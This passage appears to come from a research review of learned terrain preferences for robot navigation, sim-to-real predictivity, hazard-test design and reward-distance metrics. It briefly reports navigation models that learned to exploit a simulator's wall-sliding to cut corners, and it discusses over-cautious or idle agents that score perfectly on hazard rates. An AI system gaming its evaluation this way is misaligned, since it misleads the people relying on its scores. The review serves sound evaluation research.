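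In *Wait, That Feels Familiar* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an operator ranks known terrains by preference, in this case concrete above grass above loose marble rocks. The paper's method, PATERN, extends the ranking to terrain that looks new but feels familiar underfoot.

A Spot robot walks on the new terrain and records its camera images, body movements, joint angles and foot contacts. A network turns the non-visual measurements into a point in an eight-dimensional space, where samples of the same terrain lie close together. If the new terrain lies close enough to a known one, it gets the same rank. For instance, pebble paving gets concrete's rank because it feels like concrete. The program then retrains the visual network so the robot can recognise pebble paving before stepping on it.

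The researchers ran five trials per method in each setting. The table compares the robot before and after this adaptation. It reports average Hausdorff distances, which measure how far apart two paths get.

| Setting | What looked new | Share of path on preferred ground | Distance from a human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second site, day | Pebble paving | 94.1%, then 100% | 2.31, then 0.56 |
| Second site, night | Everything, in the dark | 71.6%, then 98.2% | 2.29, then 1.10 |
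| Third site, day | Bushes and tree shadows | 81.3%, then 100% | 2.31, then 0.86 |
| Third site, night | Everything, in the dark | 100%, then 100% | 5.76, then 0.76 |

In the last row, the robot never left preferred ground before adaptation but strayed far from the human's path. Karnan and colleagues note that a robot can score well for staying on preferred ground without reaching its goal, and a hazard rate has the same weakness. Their paper doesn't report how many of these runs failed through over-caution.

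They also adapted the robot separately for each site with data from that site, so the later trials took place on ground it had already walked on. For a longer test, they added about five minutes of data on dirt, bushes and mulch. The robot then followed a 3-mile riverside trail with one terrain-related intervention.

PATERN can't judge new terrain until the robot has stepped on it, which the researchers acknowledge may be unsafe. How terrain feels to the robot can also be a poor guide to the operator's preferences. A flower bed may feel much like a lawn, but the operator may care a great deal about which one the robot crosses.

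### Showing the robot what to prefer

Its successor, *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024), lets the operator supply the missing preference without retraining. The network takes an overhead view of the ground and three pairs of small pictures, with the preferred terrain first in each pair, and returns a cost map that fits those choices. The researchers also trained it with shuffled rankings and artificial terrain textures so that it would not rely on familiar preferences.

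The first test used aerial maps and a planner, with no physical robot. The figures below are the share of each planned path that crossed the terrain the operator liked least.

| Pictures given to PACER | Familiar places | Unseen places |
|---|---|---|
| Terrains found on the map | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| Terrains not found on the map | 16.2% | 44.0% |

When the pictures showed the wrong terrains, PACER could rely only on what it learned in training, which worked fairly well in familiar places and badly in new ones. So a person can easily correct a cost map with this method, but still has to notice which terrain is missing from the pictures.

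The physical trials used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, at four new campus locations, although the training data came from a Spot. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without crossing undesirable terrain or needing help. PACER succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, a terrain classifier in 12, and STERLING, an earlier method that learns from small patches of ground, in 6. STERLING had nearly matched PACER on maps of familiar places, but in the physical trials it often clipped the edge of terrain it should have avoided.

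PACER failed only once, so over-caution can explain at most one failure, but a needless detour that still reached the goal would count as a success. The places, the lighting and the robot's body were the main new elements. Concrete, grass and pebble paving had all appeared in training, so the 19 successes are weaker evidence about new terrain than the map tests are. PACER also assumes flat ground, and can wrongly rate a concrete kerb as a good place to drive.

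PACER has another source of over-caution, because it learns only the order of the terrains. In training, three terrains get costs of 0, 0.5 and 1 however close the operator considers them. Mao and colleagues found later that it often rejected the best path because part of it crossed mildly disliked ground. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, added a strength α between 0 and 1 to each preference, with

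difference in cost = ln((1 + α) / (1 − α)).

A strength of 0.2 gives a difference of about 0.4, and a strength of 0.8 gives about 2.2, so a robot can accept a short stretch of slightly worse ground and still go a long way around something the operator strongly dislikes. The new method, SPACER, had the lowest regret on all three aerial maps where terrain looked typical, but on only two of the four where it didn't. These were planning tests, so they don't show how a robot would perform on such ground.

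*CREStE* (2025) adds some field evidence from cities. It uses counterfactual examples to teach a robot which features of a scene should affect its route. The robot drove through an unseen 2 km urban environment with "only a handful of interventions". That is encouraging for new streets, but it is little evidence of how the robot would handle mud or brush.

### A rover that learns by getting stuck

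*Explore Where It Matters* (Levy, Bouton and colleagues, 2026) studies how a robot can cross unfamiliar ground that it can't avoid, using ERNEST, a 75 kg planetary rover that can shift its weight and crawl by moving its front axle. The method, TERRA, starts with a world model trained in simulation and corrects it while the rover drives. It prioritizes prediction errors that would most change the expected reward, and a second network predicts where such errors will occur.

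The planner scores each possible drive by

Σ γᵏ (predicted reward + λ · predicted error),

where γ discounts later steps and λ sets how strongly the rover explores. EVORA penalises ground where its predictions may be unreliable, whereas TERRA rewards the rover for actions that should reveal important errors. As the model improves, the predicted errors shrink and the rover concentrates on climbing.

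The physical test used a 15-degree slope of damp artificial Mars soil. One version of the world model had never trained on a slope, and the other had trained only on slopes with firm footing. Neither had trained on damp soil that keeps deep wheel tracks. At first, the rover dug itself in or left the course. It reached the top by the fifth trial with the version that had never trained on a slope, and by the third trial with the other. In simulation, on a steeper slope with 100 random seeds per version, about 90% of rovers succeeded on the fifth trial.

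These results show that a robot can learn to handle unfamiliar ground in very few attempts, but each failed attempt on the real slope would count toward a hazard rate. Someone can dig a rover out in a laboratory, but the rover Spirit got stuck in weak soil on Mars and its mission ended there. The trials measured climbing, so they don't show how often a more cautious rover would have turned back from a slope it could have climbed.

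As with EVORA, the researchers specified the reward. It favours forward progress and penalises drifting off course and heavy use of the suspension. TERRA needs this reward during the drive to determine which prediction errors matter, and Levy and colleagues suggest future versions could learn it. If a learned reward gave some hazard no weight, TERRA would also neglect errors in predicting that hazard.

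## Whether simulated scores predict real navigation

The field trials on natural ground usually had at most a few dozen runs per method, because each run takes time and someone has to stand by to take over. A simulator can produce thousands of runs. If a planner enters a hazard in 2% of the simulated runs, an engineer might draw any of three conclusions about a real robot, and each needs different evidence.

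- The robot's hazard rate will also be about 2%. To check this, someone has to run the same planner on the robot, on similar ground, often enough to measure a small rate. Even 150 runs without an accident show only that the rate is probably below 2%.
- The robot will be safer with this planner than with one that scored 5%. This requires several methods, each tested in simulation and on the robot. The rates can be wrong as long as the order is right.
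- A particular failure can happen, such as a planner crossing lava because its reward omits lava. A controlled experiment can establish this by changing the suspected cause and keeping everything else fixed. To extend the conclusion to robots, the experimenter also has to show that the failure doesn't depend on a quirk of the simulator.

### Correlating paired scores

To test a simulator's ranking, researchers run the same set of methods in the simulator and on the robot. Each method i then has a simulated score xᵢ and a real score yᵢ. The Pearson correlation between them is

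corr = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Suppose three planners have these hazard rates on a robot and in two simulators.

| Planner | Robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 1% | 24% |
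| Q | 22% | 2% | 22% |
| R | 24% | 3% | 20% |

Simulator A has a correlation of 1 with the robot and ranks the planners perfectly, even though P's real hazard rate is twenty times its simulated one. The correlation formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, so constant errors and errors of scale don't change the correlation. Simulator B is never wrong by more than 4 points, but its correlation is −1, and an engineer who trusted it would choose the worst planner.

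*DREAM* (2026) reports a milder case of simulator A with a robot arm. Three policies ranked in the same order in a simulated reconstruction as on the real arm, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real ones. Three policies is a small sample, since a random ordering would be right one time in six. With only two methods, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

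### Nine models in a scanned room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared simulated and real results for indoor navigation. They set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and made a 3D scan of each. Nine neural-network models then had to reach given points in the scans and in the real room, where they controlled a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The models differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used to train them, and none had trained in this room. Each model made five trips three times in each arrangement, both in simulation and in the real room, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

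A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. A second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), is zero for a failed run. For a successful run, it is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took.

The researchers first used the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation contest, with small changes to match the robot. Almost every model succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, so the simulated results gave little basis for ranking the models.

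The models had also learned to exploit how the simulator handled collisions. When a robot drove into a wall, the simulator let it slide along the surface instead of stopping it, so models cut corners by pushing against obstacles. The simulator measured each slide as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, which made some paths appear shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot could not slide along walls because its bump sensors stopped it on contact.

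Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation between simulated and real scores was highest with sliding off and no random error.

| Simulator settings | Correlation for success | Correlation for SPL | Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
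| Adjusted | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

The typical gap between simulated and real SPL also fell, from about 0.14 to 0.05, based on the published averages.

The adjusted correlations are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room. Much of the improvement is likely still real, since a robot that stops on contact can't slide.

The match between the scan and the real room also seems to have mattered. Kadian and colleagues scored the nine models in scans of other buildings, again with sliding off. Those SPL scores had a correlation of only about 0.24 with the robot's scores in the real room, compared with about 0.74 with sliding on. Turning sliding off therefore improved prediction in the scan of the real room but worsened it in scans of other buildings. Nine models are too few to explain why. *What do we learn from a large-scale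 study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that matching conditions mattered in a similar way for robot hands and arms. The correlation was −0.475 for a general set of simulated tasks and 0.895 for simulations built to resemble the real set-up. No such matched simulation is available for terrain that nobody has mapped.

### Later indoor comparisons

Sliding still affects results. In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested systems that follow spoken-style directions such as "go past the sofa". They kept the systems and routes the same and changed only what happened on contact.

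| System | Success with sliding | Success when contact blocks movement |
|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 57.1% | 30.3% |
| JanusVLN | 58.0% | 24.8% |
| DualVLN | 65.3% | 51.5% |

JanusVLN went from slightly ahead of StreamVLN to more than 5 points behind it. The study by He and colleagues included no robot tests of either system, so it can't show which ranking is right.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) tested JanusVLN on a wheeled robot. The researchers gave JanusVLN and another system, CLASH, 100 tasks each in ten real places.

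| System | Benchmark success | Success on the robot | Robot runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASH | 66% | 51% | 7% |
| JanusVLN | 61% | 22% | 51% |

The benchmark ranked CLASH and JanusVLN in the right order but badly understated the difference between them. JanusVLN's 22% is close to its score with sliding disabled, but this may be a coincidence, since the places and rules differed. The robot used lidar with CLASH and only a camera with JanusVLN, so the results compare whole systems. CLASH's collisions all involved steps lower than the lidar's scanning plane. A simulator would reproduce that failure only if it modelled the sensor's height.

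Lee, Heo and colleagues focused on collisions in *RVN-Bench* (2026), a simulated test in scans of real buildings where any contact ends the run. They trained a model called NoMaD on simulated recordings and ran it on a Jackal robot in an office and a house. The model reached its first goal in 75% of simulated runs and 60% of 20 real ones. With so few real runs, the true real-world success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the simulated and real rates may not differ. But collisions rose from 31 per kilometre in simulation to 196 in the real buildings. A success rate can miss this kind of difference, as *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) also warns.

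The RVN-Bench results can't show whether the simulator's ranking of methods holds on a real robot. Lee and colleagues tested three versions of NoMaD, each trained on different data, on the robot, but report a simulated score for only one. They did not run the robot with the method that did best in simulation, at 3.6 collisions per kilometre.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) provide a larger set of paired simulated and real scores in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*. They tested six systems on simulated obstacle courses and then on a Jackal robot in three real places, with three trials in each.

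| System | Simulated success | Successful real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, 50 training courses | 65% | 2 of 9 |
| Basic network, 250 training courses | 74% | 9 of 9 |
| Network with a short memory | 68% | 7 of 9 |
| Network trained with a safety constraint | 74% | 6 of 9 |
| Planner with a learned model of movement | 70% | 6 of 9 |
| DWA, a classical planner | 82% | 8 of 9 |

The simulated and real scores have a correlation of about 0.69, which drops to about 0.44 without the basic network trained on 50 courses. The weakest system in simulation was also the weakest on the robot, but the simulated scores were a poor guide to the order of the others. Memory added only 3 points in simulation but made a large difference on the robot. Xu and colleagues suggest that past observations are more useful in the real world because it is less predictable.

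Simulated scores can also be too low. *GASE* (2026) reports a navigation task in which a model succeeded less often in simulation than on the robot, because the simulator treated collisions more strictly. Engineers therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a standard amount from each one.

### A hillside in simulation and in Michigan

Simulations of outdoor navigation also have to reproduce how the ground behaves. *Verti-Arena* (2025) describes a physical indoor course with several terrains, built partly because simulators often use idealised models of friction, sinking wheels and rolling gravel.

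In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from drone images of a rough, hilly site in Michigan. They compared two planners for a full-size off-road vehicle, neither of which used a learned reward. The older planner treated the ground under the vehicle as locally flat, while the new one also predicted how the suspension and body would move. In 9,900 simulated runs at 5 to 10 metres per second, the new planner rolled the vehicle over less often wherever there was a clear difference.

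On the real hill, the new planner completed all 24 of its runs and the older one completed 23 of 24. This is consistent with the simulated ranking but is only weak evidence for it, since a planner that completes all 24 runs could still have a failure rate of nearly 12%. The real runs also stayed at or below 5.5 metres per second for safety, and used only the easier of two routes, in one direction. They therefore did not test the simulated rollover rates at the highest speeds.

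In the one failure, the vehicle slipped sideways after a rough ridge and headed for some trees, and the safety driver took over. The ground may help to explain the lack of rollovers. The planners used an assumed tyre friction of 0.6 in simulation and 0.4 on the real hill. At 0.4, the tyres would slide before a turn on flat ground could tip the vehicle.

The trials give better support to the mechanism proposed by Baxter and colleagues, who attribute the older planner's failure to vehicle movements that its model leaves out. The older planner's vehicle repeatedly swung wide after the ridge, where bouncing and suspension movement were strongest, while the new planner's vehicle kept closer to its route.

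### No paired test of learned rewards

None of these comparisons tests whether a learned reward transfers to new terrain. A targeted search found no study that scored the same learned reward models both on a grid or flat map and on a physical robot. Without such paired scores, nobody can calculate how well simulated results correlate with real ones for Lavaland or the tests that followed it. No measurements support using these tests' hazard rates to predict a robot's, or expecting the methods to rank in the same order on a robot.

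The closest link to real navigation is *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, which moves the forgotten-terrain problem from a grid to a simulated three-dimensional village. A person drove a simulated Warthog robot through an area without mud and kept almost entirely to asphalt. Standard inverse reinforcement learning gave grass a weight of −0.304 and left mud at its initial value of zero, so the robot preferred mud to grass, as a literal agent on the fifteen-cell map prefers lava to grass. On three test routes, mud made up 31%, 17% and 90% of its path.

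With the paper's Bayesian method and a uniform prior, those shares fell to 21%, 0% and 0%, although the second route became 63% longer. The method has a rule that gives very uncertain terrain the lowest candidate weight, here −2. But mud received the posterior mean, −0.687, so the rule never took effect. The robot probably avoided mud mainly because the researchers had chosen candidate weights (−2, −1, 0 and 1) that average −0.5.

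The experiment shows that a missing weight can cause the same failure when the robot has realistic steering limits and an ordinary route planner. But the simulator supplied the correct terrain labels, and the robot mapped the area before planning.

Small testbeds can still support the claim that a failure mechanism exists. The case for the missing lava weight is especially strong because the Lavaland derivation holds for any reward that is a weighted sum of features, whether on a grid or a hillside. Wall-sliding also occurred reliably in simulation, but it depended on a contact rule that doesn't hold for real walls.

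Researchers could use Kadian and colleagues' design to collect the missing pairs of simulated and real scores. They could train nine reward models without any hazard present, then add a coloured mat to stand in for lava, which a robot could enter without damage. They would count how often a robot using each model drives onto the mat, both in the real room and in a simulation built from a scan of it. The 405 real runs in the original study took about a working week.

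### What passing a grid test is worth

Leike and colleagues called their grids highly abstract and warned that each hidden performance function was tailored to its map and might not apply to other versions of the same problem. They argued that an agent that fails these minimal checks will probably fail in a more complicated place, but they did not claim that passing predicts success there. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) also uses toy environments, including one with lava, to isolate the effect of a wrong assumption about the person's options and to keep the Bayesian calculation manageable.

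A failure in simulation can be more informative than a pass. In a hypothetical case, 30% of methods would be safe on a robot, and 95% of the safe methods and 60% of the unsafe ones pass a grid test. A failure then lowers the probability that a method is safe from 30% to about 5%, while a pass raises it only to about 40%. If 90% of the unsafe methods passed, a pass would raise it only to about 31%.

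The main objection to relying on a passing score is that many unsafe methods may also pass grid tests, partly because these tests supply convenient features. In two versions of Lavaland, the terrain indicators were exact, but a real robot's classifier may misidentify even ordinary ground. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a reward-learning method on a simulated five-by-five grid where the reward depends on two features, the distance to the goal and the distance to an obstacle. The method has to learn how much each feature matters, but it doesn't have to discover from sensor data that an obstacle is relevant.

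The experimenter also knows the hazard in advance. A method that avoids all unfamiliar terrain will pass on a map like Lavaland's, but the same rule could leave a real robot stuck at the edge of a harmless gravel path.

Exact planning also makes the test easier. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* solves its maps with value iteration, a standard algorithm that can find the best policy on a small grid. A robot has to plan with limited time and an imperfect model of its own movement, so it can slide into a hazard that its reward model penalises correctly, and the grid test doesn't measure that risk.

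A failure in simulation may not predict a failure on a real robot either. GPT-5-mini walked into lava because it misjudged its column in a text map, which is weak evidence about a robot that measures its position directly. The agents that failed in 2017 when the lava was moved had trained on a single layout, so the result may not apply to agents with more varied training. The argument for using simulation as a minimal check is strongest when the experimenter has traced a failure to something the robot would share, such as a reward function with no weight for the terrain ahead.

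## How the design of a test shapes its result

Before any agent runs, the experimenter decides what the map contains, what will change and what to measure. The main tests differ widely in these choices.

| Test | Source of the reward | Who answers or labels | What changes | Hazard in the agent's input | Planner | Measure | Run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Lavaland | Written proxy | Program | Lava appears | Own indicator in one of four versions | Worst case over the posterior | Hazard rate | Simulation |
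| Mindermann and colleagues, Chilly World | Choices between reward functions | Program | Objects move | Distance to each object | Posterior mean | Regret | Simulation |
| Liampas, batches of maps | Choices between reward functions | Program | New features appear | Own feature | Mean or cautious | Regret, variance | Simulation |
| Simulated village with mud | Human driving | One driver | Mud appears | Correct terrain label | Route planner with risk-adjusted weights | Share of path on mud | Simulation |
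| Reddy and colleagues, square with a trap | Labels on imagined movements | Program | Starting corner | Position only | Average of an ensemble | Success and crash rates | Simulation |
| Rahtz and colleagues, apples and cliffs | Sketches on imagined videos | Contractors | Start and apple positions | Camera image | Best of 128 simulated plans | Apples, falls | Simulation |
| Leike and colleagues, moved lava | True reward | Nobody | Lava moves | Marked on the map | Trained policy | True reward | Simulation |
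| Baur and colleagues, noisy grids | Four kinds of feedback | Program | Movement becomes random | Stays in place | New policy at each noise level | True reward | Simulation |
| Triest and colleagues, off-road course | Human driving | Drivers | Little new terrain | Height, slope, roughness | Cautious cost for each cell | Interventions | Real vehicle |

Only Lavaland, Liampas's batches and the village add terrain that was missing from training, and all three ran in simulation. No test in the table changes the sensor readings for familiar ground. Wibowo and colleagues found the same gap in the studies they mapped onto their taxonomy.

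### The amount of hazard and the length of the detour

Suppose a fraction q of the cells is hazardous, each cell independently of the others, and an agent ignores the hazards. The probability that a path of L cells meets at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^L.

If each cell on a path carries an independent 5% chance of a hazard, the chance of meeting at least one hazard rises from 40% on a 10-cell path to 64% on a 20-cell path. The same agent therefore looks much worse on a larger map, where paths are longer, and hazard rates from maps of different sizes are hard to compare.

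Clustering matters as much as length. If a robot crosses a map of 20 by 20 cells along a randomly chosen row, and each cell independently has a 5% chance of being lava, the robot meets lava in 64% of runs. If the same amount of lava forms one block, four rows high and five columns wide, the robot meets lava in only 20% of runs but crosses five lava cells each time. The average is one lava cell per run in both cases.

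Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the Lavaland generator to penalise maps whose mix of terrain strayed from a target, to keep the amount of lava similar from map to map. The penalty doesn't control how often lava lies on the direct route. They also ran a literal agent on the same maps, which provides a baseline for the other hazard rates.

The map also needs a safe route. If lava stretches from one edge of the map to the other, no agent can reach the goal without entering it. An ordinary route search with the lava cells blocked shows whether a safe route exists and how much longer it is than the direct one.

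On the fifteen-cell map, the detour around the lava is only two moves longer, so a robot with a lava weight of −3 takes it just as a robot with a weight of −100 does. The test can't distinguish these reward models, although the first robot would drive through lava to save four moves. An experimenter can estimate the learned penalty by lengthening the detour until the robot stops taking it.

A very long detour causes the opposite problem. If lava carries a 100-point penalty and the safe route is 120 moves longer, crossing earns the higher true reward. A hazard rate would count the crossing as a failure even though its regret is zero.

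### Controls

An idle agent can have a perfect hazard rate, so an experimenter can include one for comparison, along with an agent that has the true reward. The experimenter can also add maps where the unfamiliar terrain is harmless or valuable.

Suppose the middle cell of the fifteen-cell map is lava in one run, harmless gravel in another, and a charging pad worth a one-time 10 points in a third. None of these terrains appeared in training.

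| Agent | Runs that enter lava | Targets reached | Regret, lava | Regret, gravel | Regret, charging pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing for 20 moves | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 24 | 26 | 36 |
| Avoids all unfamiliar cells | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Literal, with a weight of zero | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the true reward | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing gets the same hazard rate as an agent with the true reward. Counting the targets reached distinguishes the two, but an over-cautious agent still looks perfect unless the map includes terrain where caution can be a mistake, such as gravel or a charging pad. Tests should therefore use maps with such terrain and report task success and regret alongside the hazard rate.

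The agent with the true reward is also the right comparison on slippery ground, because even that agent will sometimes fall. If obstacles move, the idle agent is a useful comparison too, since it may get hit while standing still.

Reddy and colleagues used similar controls. Their lower limit was an agent that moved at random. For the upper limit, they gave their planner a reward model trained on 100 expert paths and 100 random ones, balanced across good, unsafe and neutral movements. If the agent using this model had failed too, the cause would more likely have been the planner than the choice of questions.

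### Seeds and maps

If the true hazard rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures on n independent maps is (1 − p)^n. For 100 maps, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only hazard rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Retraining an agent on the same map is a poor substitute for testing on independent maps. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, so changing it produces a new agent on the same map. If a method fails on one map in five, whatever the seed, a test with 20 seeds on a single map has an 80% chance of finding no failure. With one seed on each of 20 independent maps, that chance is about 1%.

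The trap test used three seeds and one trap. The absence of failures across the seeds is some evidence that the result was not due to chance in training, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trap were elsewhere.

The test suite in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) has 100 fixed levels of each type, and an agent plays each level 10 times. Wainwright and Eckersley used a program to generate the levels because small hand-made maps make what they call "safety by overfitting" more likely. But each of their histograms shows only one trained agent, so readers can learn little from them about how much the results depend on luck in training.

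Nor are 1,000 runs on 100 levels worth 1,000 independent runs. If ρ is the correlation between repeated runs on one level, they carry about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. That is about 180 if ρ is 0.5, and only 100 if every repeat ends the same way.

Discarding runs can distort a result more than having too few. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their 20 seeds because one of their algorithms sometimes collapsed in training. This is defensible for comparing typical scores, but it can hide failures in a hazard test. If four of 20 agents entered the lava and had the lowest scores, dropping the worst five would lower the measured hazard rate from 20% to zero.

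### Entering a hazard and damaging the surroundings

A hazard rate measures how often an agent enters dangerous places, so it doesn't capture harm from what the agent leaves behind. On the box-pushing map, if the agent takes the short route to the goal, it pushes the box down to a spot from which the box can't be retrieved. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box right and can still push it back. Neither route enters a hazard, so the hazard rate would be zero for both.

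An alternative is to count irreversible actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, object that such a count ignores the size of the harm. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, which is irreversible, and setting fire to the kitchen after that adds no further penalty.

The agent earns a reward for keeping later tasks possible. Each task is to reach some state of the world, and it adds γ^n to the reward if the agent could reach that state in n steps, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Burning the kitchen makes many more of these tasks impossible than breaking an egg does.

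This creates a new problem, because the agent gains by preventing other people's irreversible actions. It might take away someone's lunch, since eating the lunch would rule out every future task that involves it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's situation with the one that would have arisen had it done nothing. In a world without randomness, each task then earns

γ^max(n, n′),

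where n′ is the number of steps needed from the do-nothing situation. With γ at 0.9, a task four steps away in both situations earns 0.66. If the agent's actions have made it ten steps away, it earns 0.35, and if they have made it impossible, it earns nothing. But if the lunch would have been gone anyway, n′ is infinite, and taking the lunch gains the agent nothing. On their gridworlds, this version avoided both side effects and interference. A reward for reversibility failed to prevent side effects when the task itself required something irreversible.

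The starting point of the comparison matters too. Suppose a robot opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. If the robot's behavior is compared with doing nothing from the start, leaving the door open counts as breaking the vase. If the comparison begins once the door is open, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot has no incentive to shut the door.

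SafeLife includes the do-nothing comparison in its score. Patterns grow and die on grids of 26 by 26 cells under the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which the number of living neighbours determines whether a cell lives or dies. The agent earns points for creating patterns in some places or removing unwanted ones. The fragile green patterns nearby are not part of the reward.

To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world run for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. They then calculate how far the green cells in one would have to move to match the other. Moving a cell one space adds about 0.2 to the side-effect score, moving it ten spaces adds about 0.96, and a cell that has vanished adds 1.

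They also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows the results for removing patterns on levels where some cells keep producing new yellow growth at random. All scores are fractions of the maximum.

| Penalty | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
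| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The agent with the best record on green patterns did almost nothing. At the middle settings, agents suppressed the yellow growth because any new growth counted as a change from the starting state. On a separate task where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

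An agent that does nothing still scores about 0.1 for yellow patterns, because two random histories never match exactly. Without the idle agent as a control, the 0.11 in the last row would look like harm.

Wainwright and Eckersley warn against using the test's own measure as a training penalty, because agents would then learn to do well on the test rather than to avoid side effects in general. A hazard test has the same weakness if its designers choose a planner using the same set-ups on which they will score it, as in Lavaland.

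### Comparing reward functions without running an agent

An experimenter who knows the true reward can also skip the agent and measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a simple reason for doing so in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but a program learns the order A, C, B. A robot that follows the learned order goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

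Their distance is EPIC, which Baur and colleagues used on their grids, and it works in two steps. The first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as a bonus for approaching the target that the robot loses again when it moves away. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where the average E runs over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of movements, and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

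The movements chosen for the comparison can decide its result. In the lava example, leaving out the target, the reward for a movement depends only on the cell entered, so the first step just subtracts a constant. If the chosen movements enter only dirt and grass, the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly and their distance is 0. With the mixture of terrain on Lavaland's test map, the correlation is about −0.08 and the distance about 0.74. Like a training map, a direct comparison misses any terrain that nobody thought to include.

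Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy under the learned reward is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance, even in an unseen environment. The multiple includes a factor K, which depends on how well the collection covers the movements the best policies make. If one of these policies enters lava and the collection contains no movements into lava, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not hold. Covering every possible movement equally keeps K finite, at no more than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. On the fifteen-cell map that limit is 900, and the bound multiplies K by a further 16, so the bound is of little use unless the distance is tiny.

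Covering every movement has another drawback. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that EPIC evaluates rewards on movements that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has had no training on these movements, so its values for them are arbitrary. Even on a ten-by-ten grid, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) count at least 10,000 conceivable movements in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, of which an agent that steps to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400.

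Wulfe and colleagues propose a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the robot's movement to stay close to what is physically possible. They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm, using one reward model trained on numerical scores and another trained on preferences between paths.

| Learned from | EPIC distance to the true reward | DARD distance | True reward earned by its policy |
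|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4. EPIC placed the preference model slightly closer to the true reward than the other learned model, although the preference model's policy did far worse. DARD ranked the two correctly. This comparison covers only two learned models, but a more artificial check gave a similar result. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct for every possible movement and random for impossible ones. In a task with moving balls to avoid, its EPIC distance was about 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0, and a policy trained on it did as well as the others.

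DARD assumes that the robot will move in much the same way after deployment, so it suits a test with new terrain and familiar movement, but not one that makes the ground slippery. Gleave and colleagues included impossible movements on purpose, because a change in the environment may make them possible. Noise also easily distorts DARD's results when neighbouring movements have nearly the same reward, as they do when the reward is the distance to a goal.

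Both distances become less reliable when the data omit many movements. Nyanhongo and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one reward in an eight-state world by adding bonuses that don't affect the best policy. EPIC's first step should give the same value for every version, and with complete data it did. The standard deviation of the values was 2.84 with about a third of the movements missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, was more stable because it averages over the movements that the data contain.

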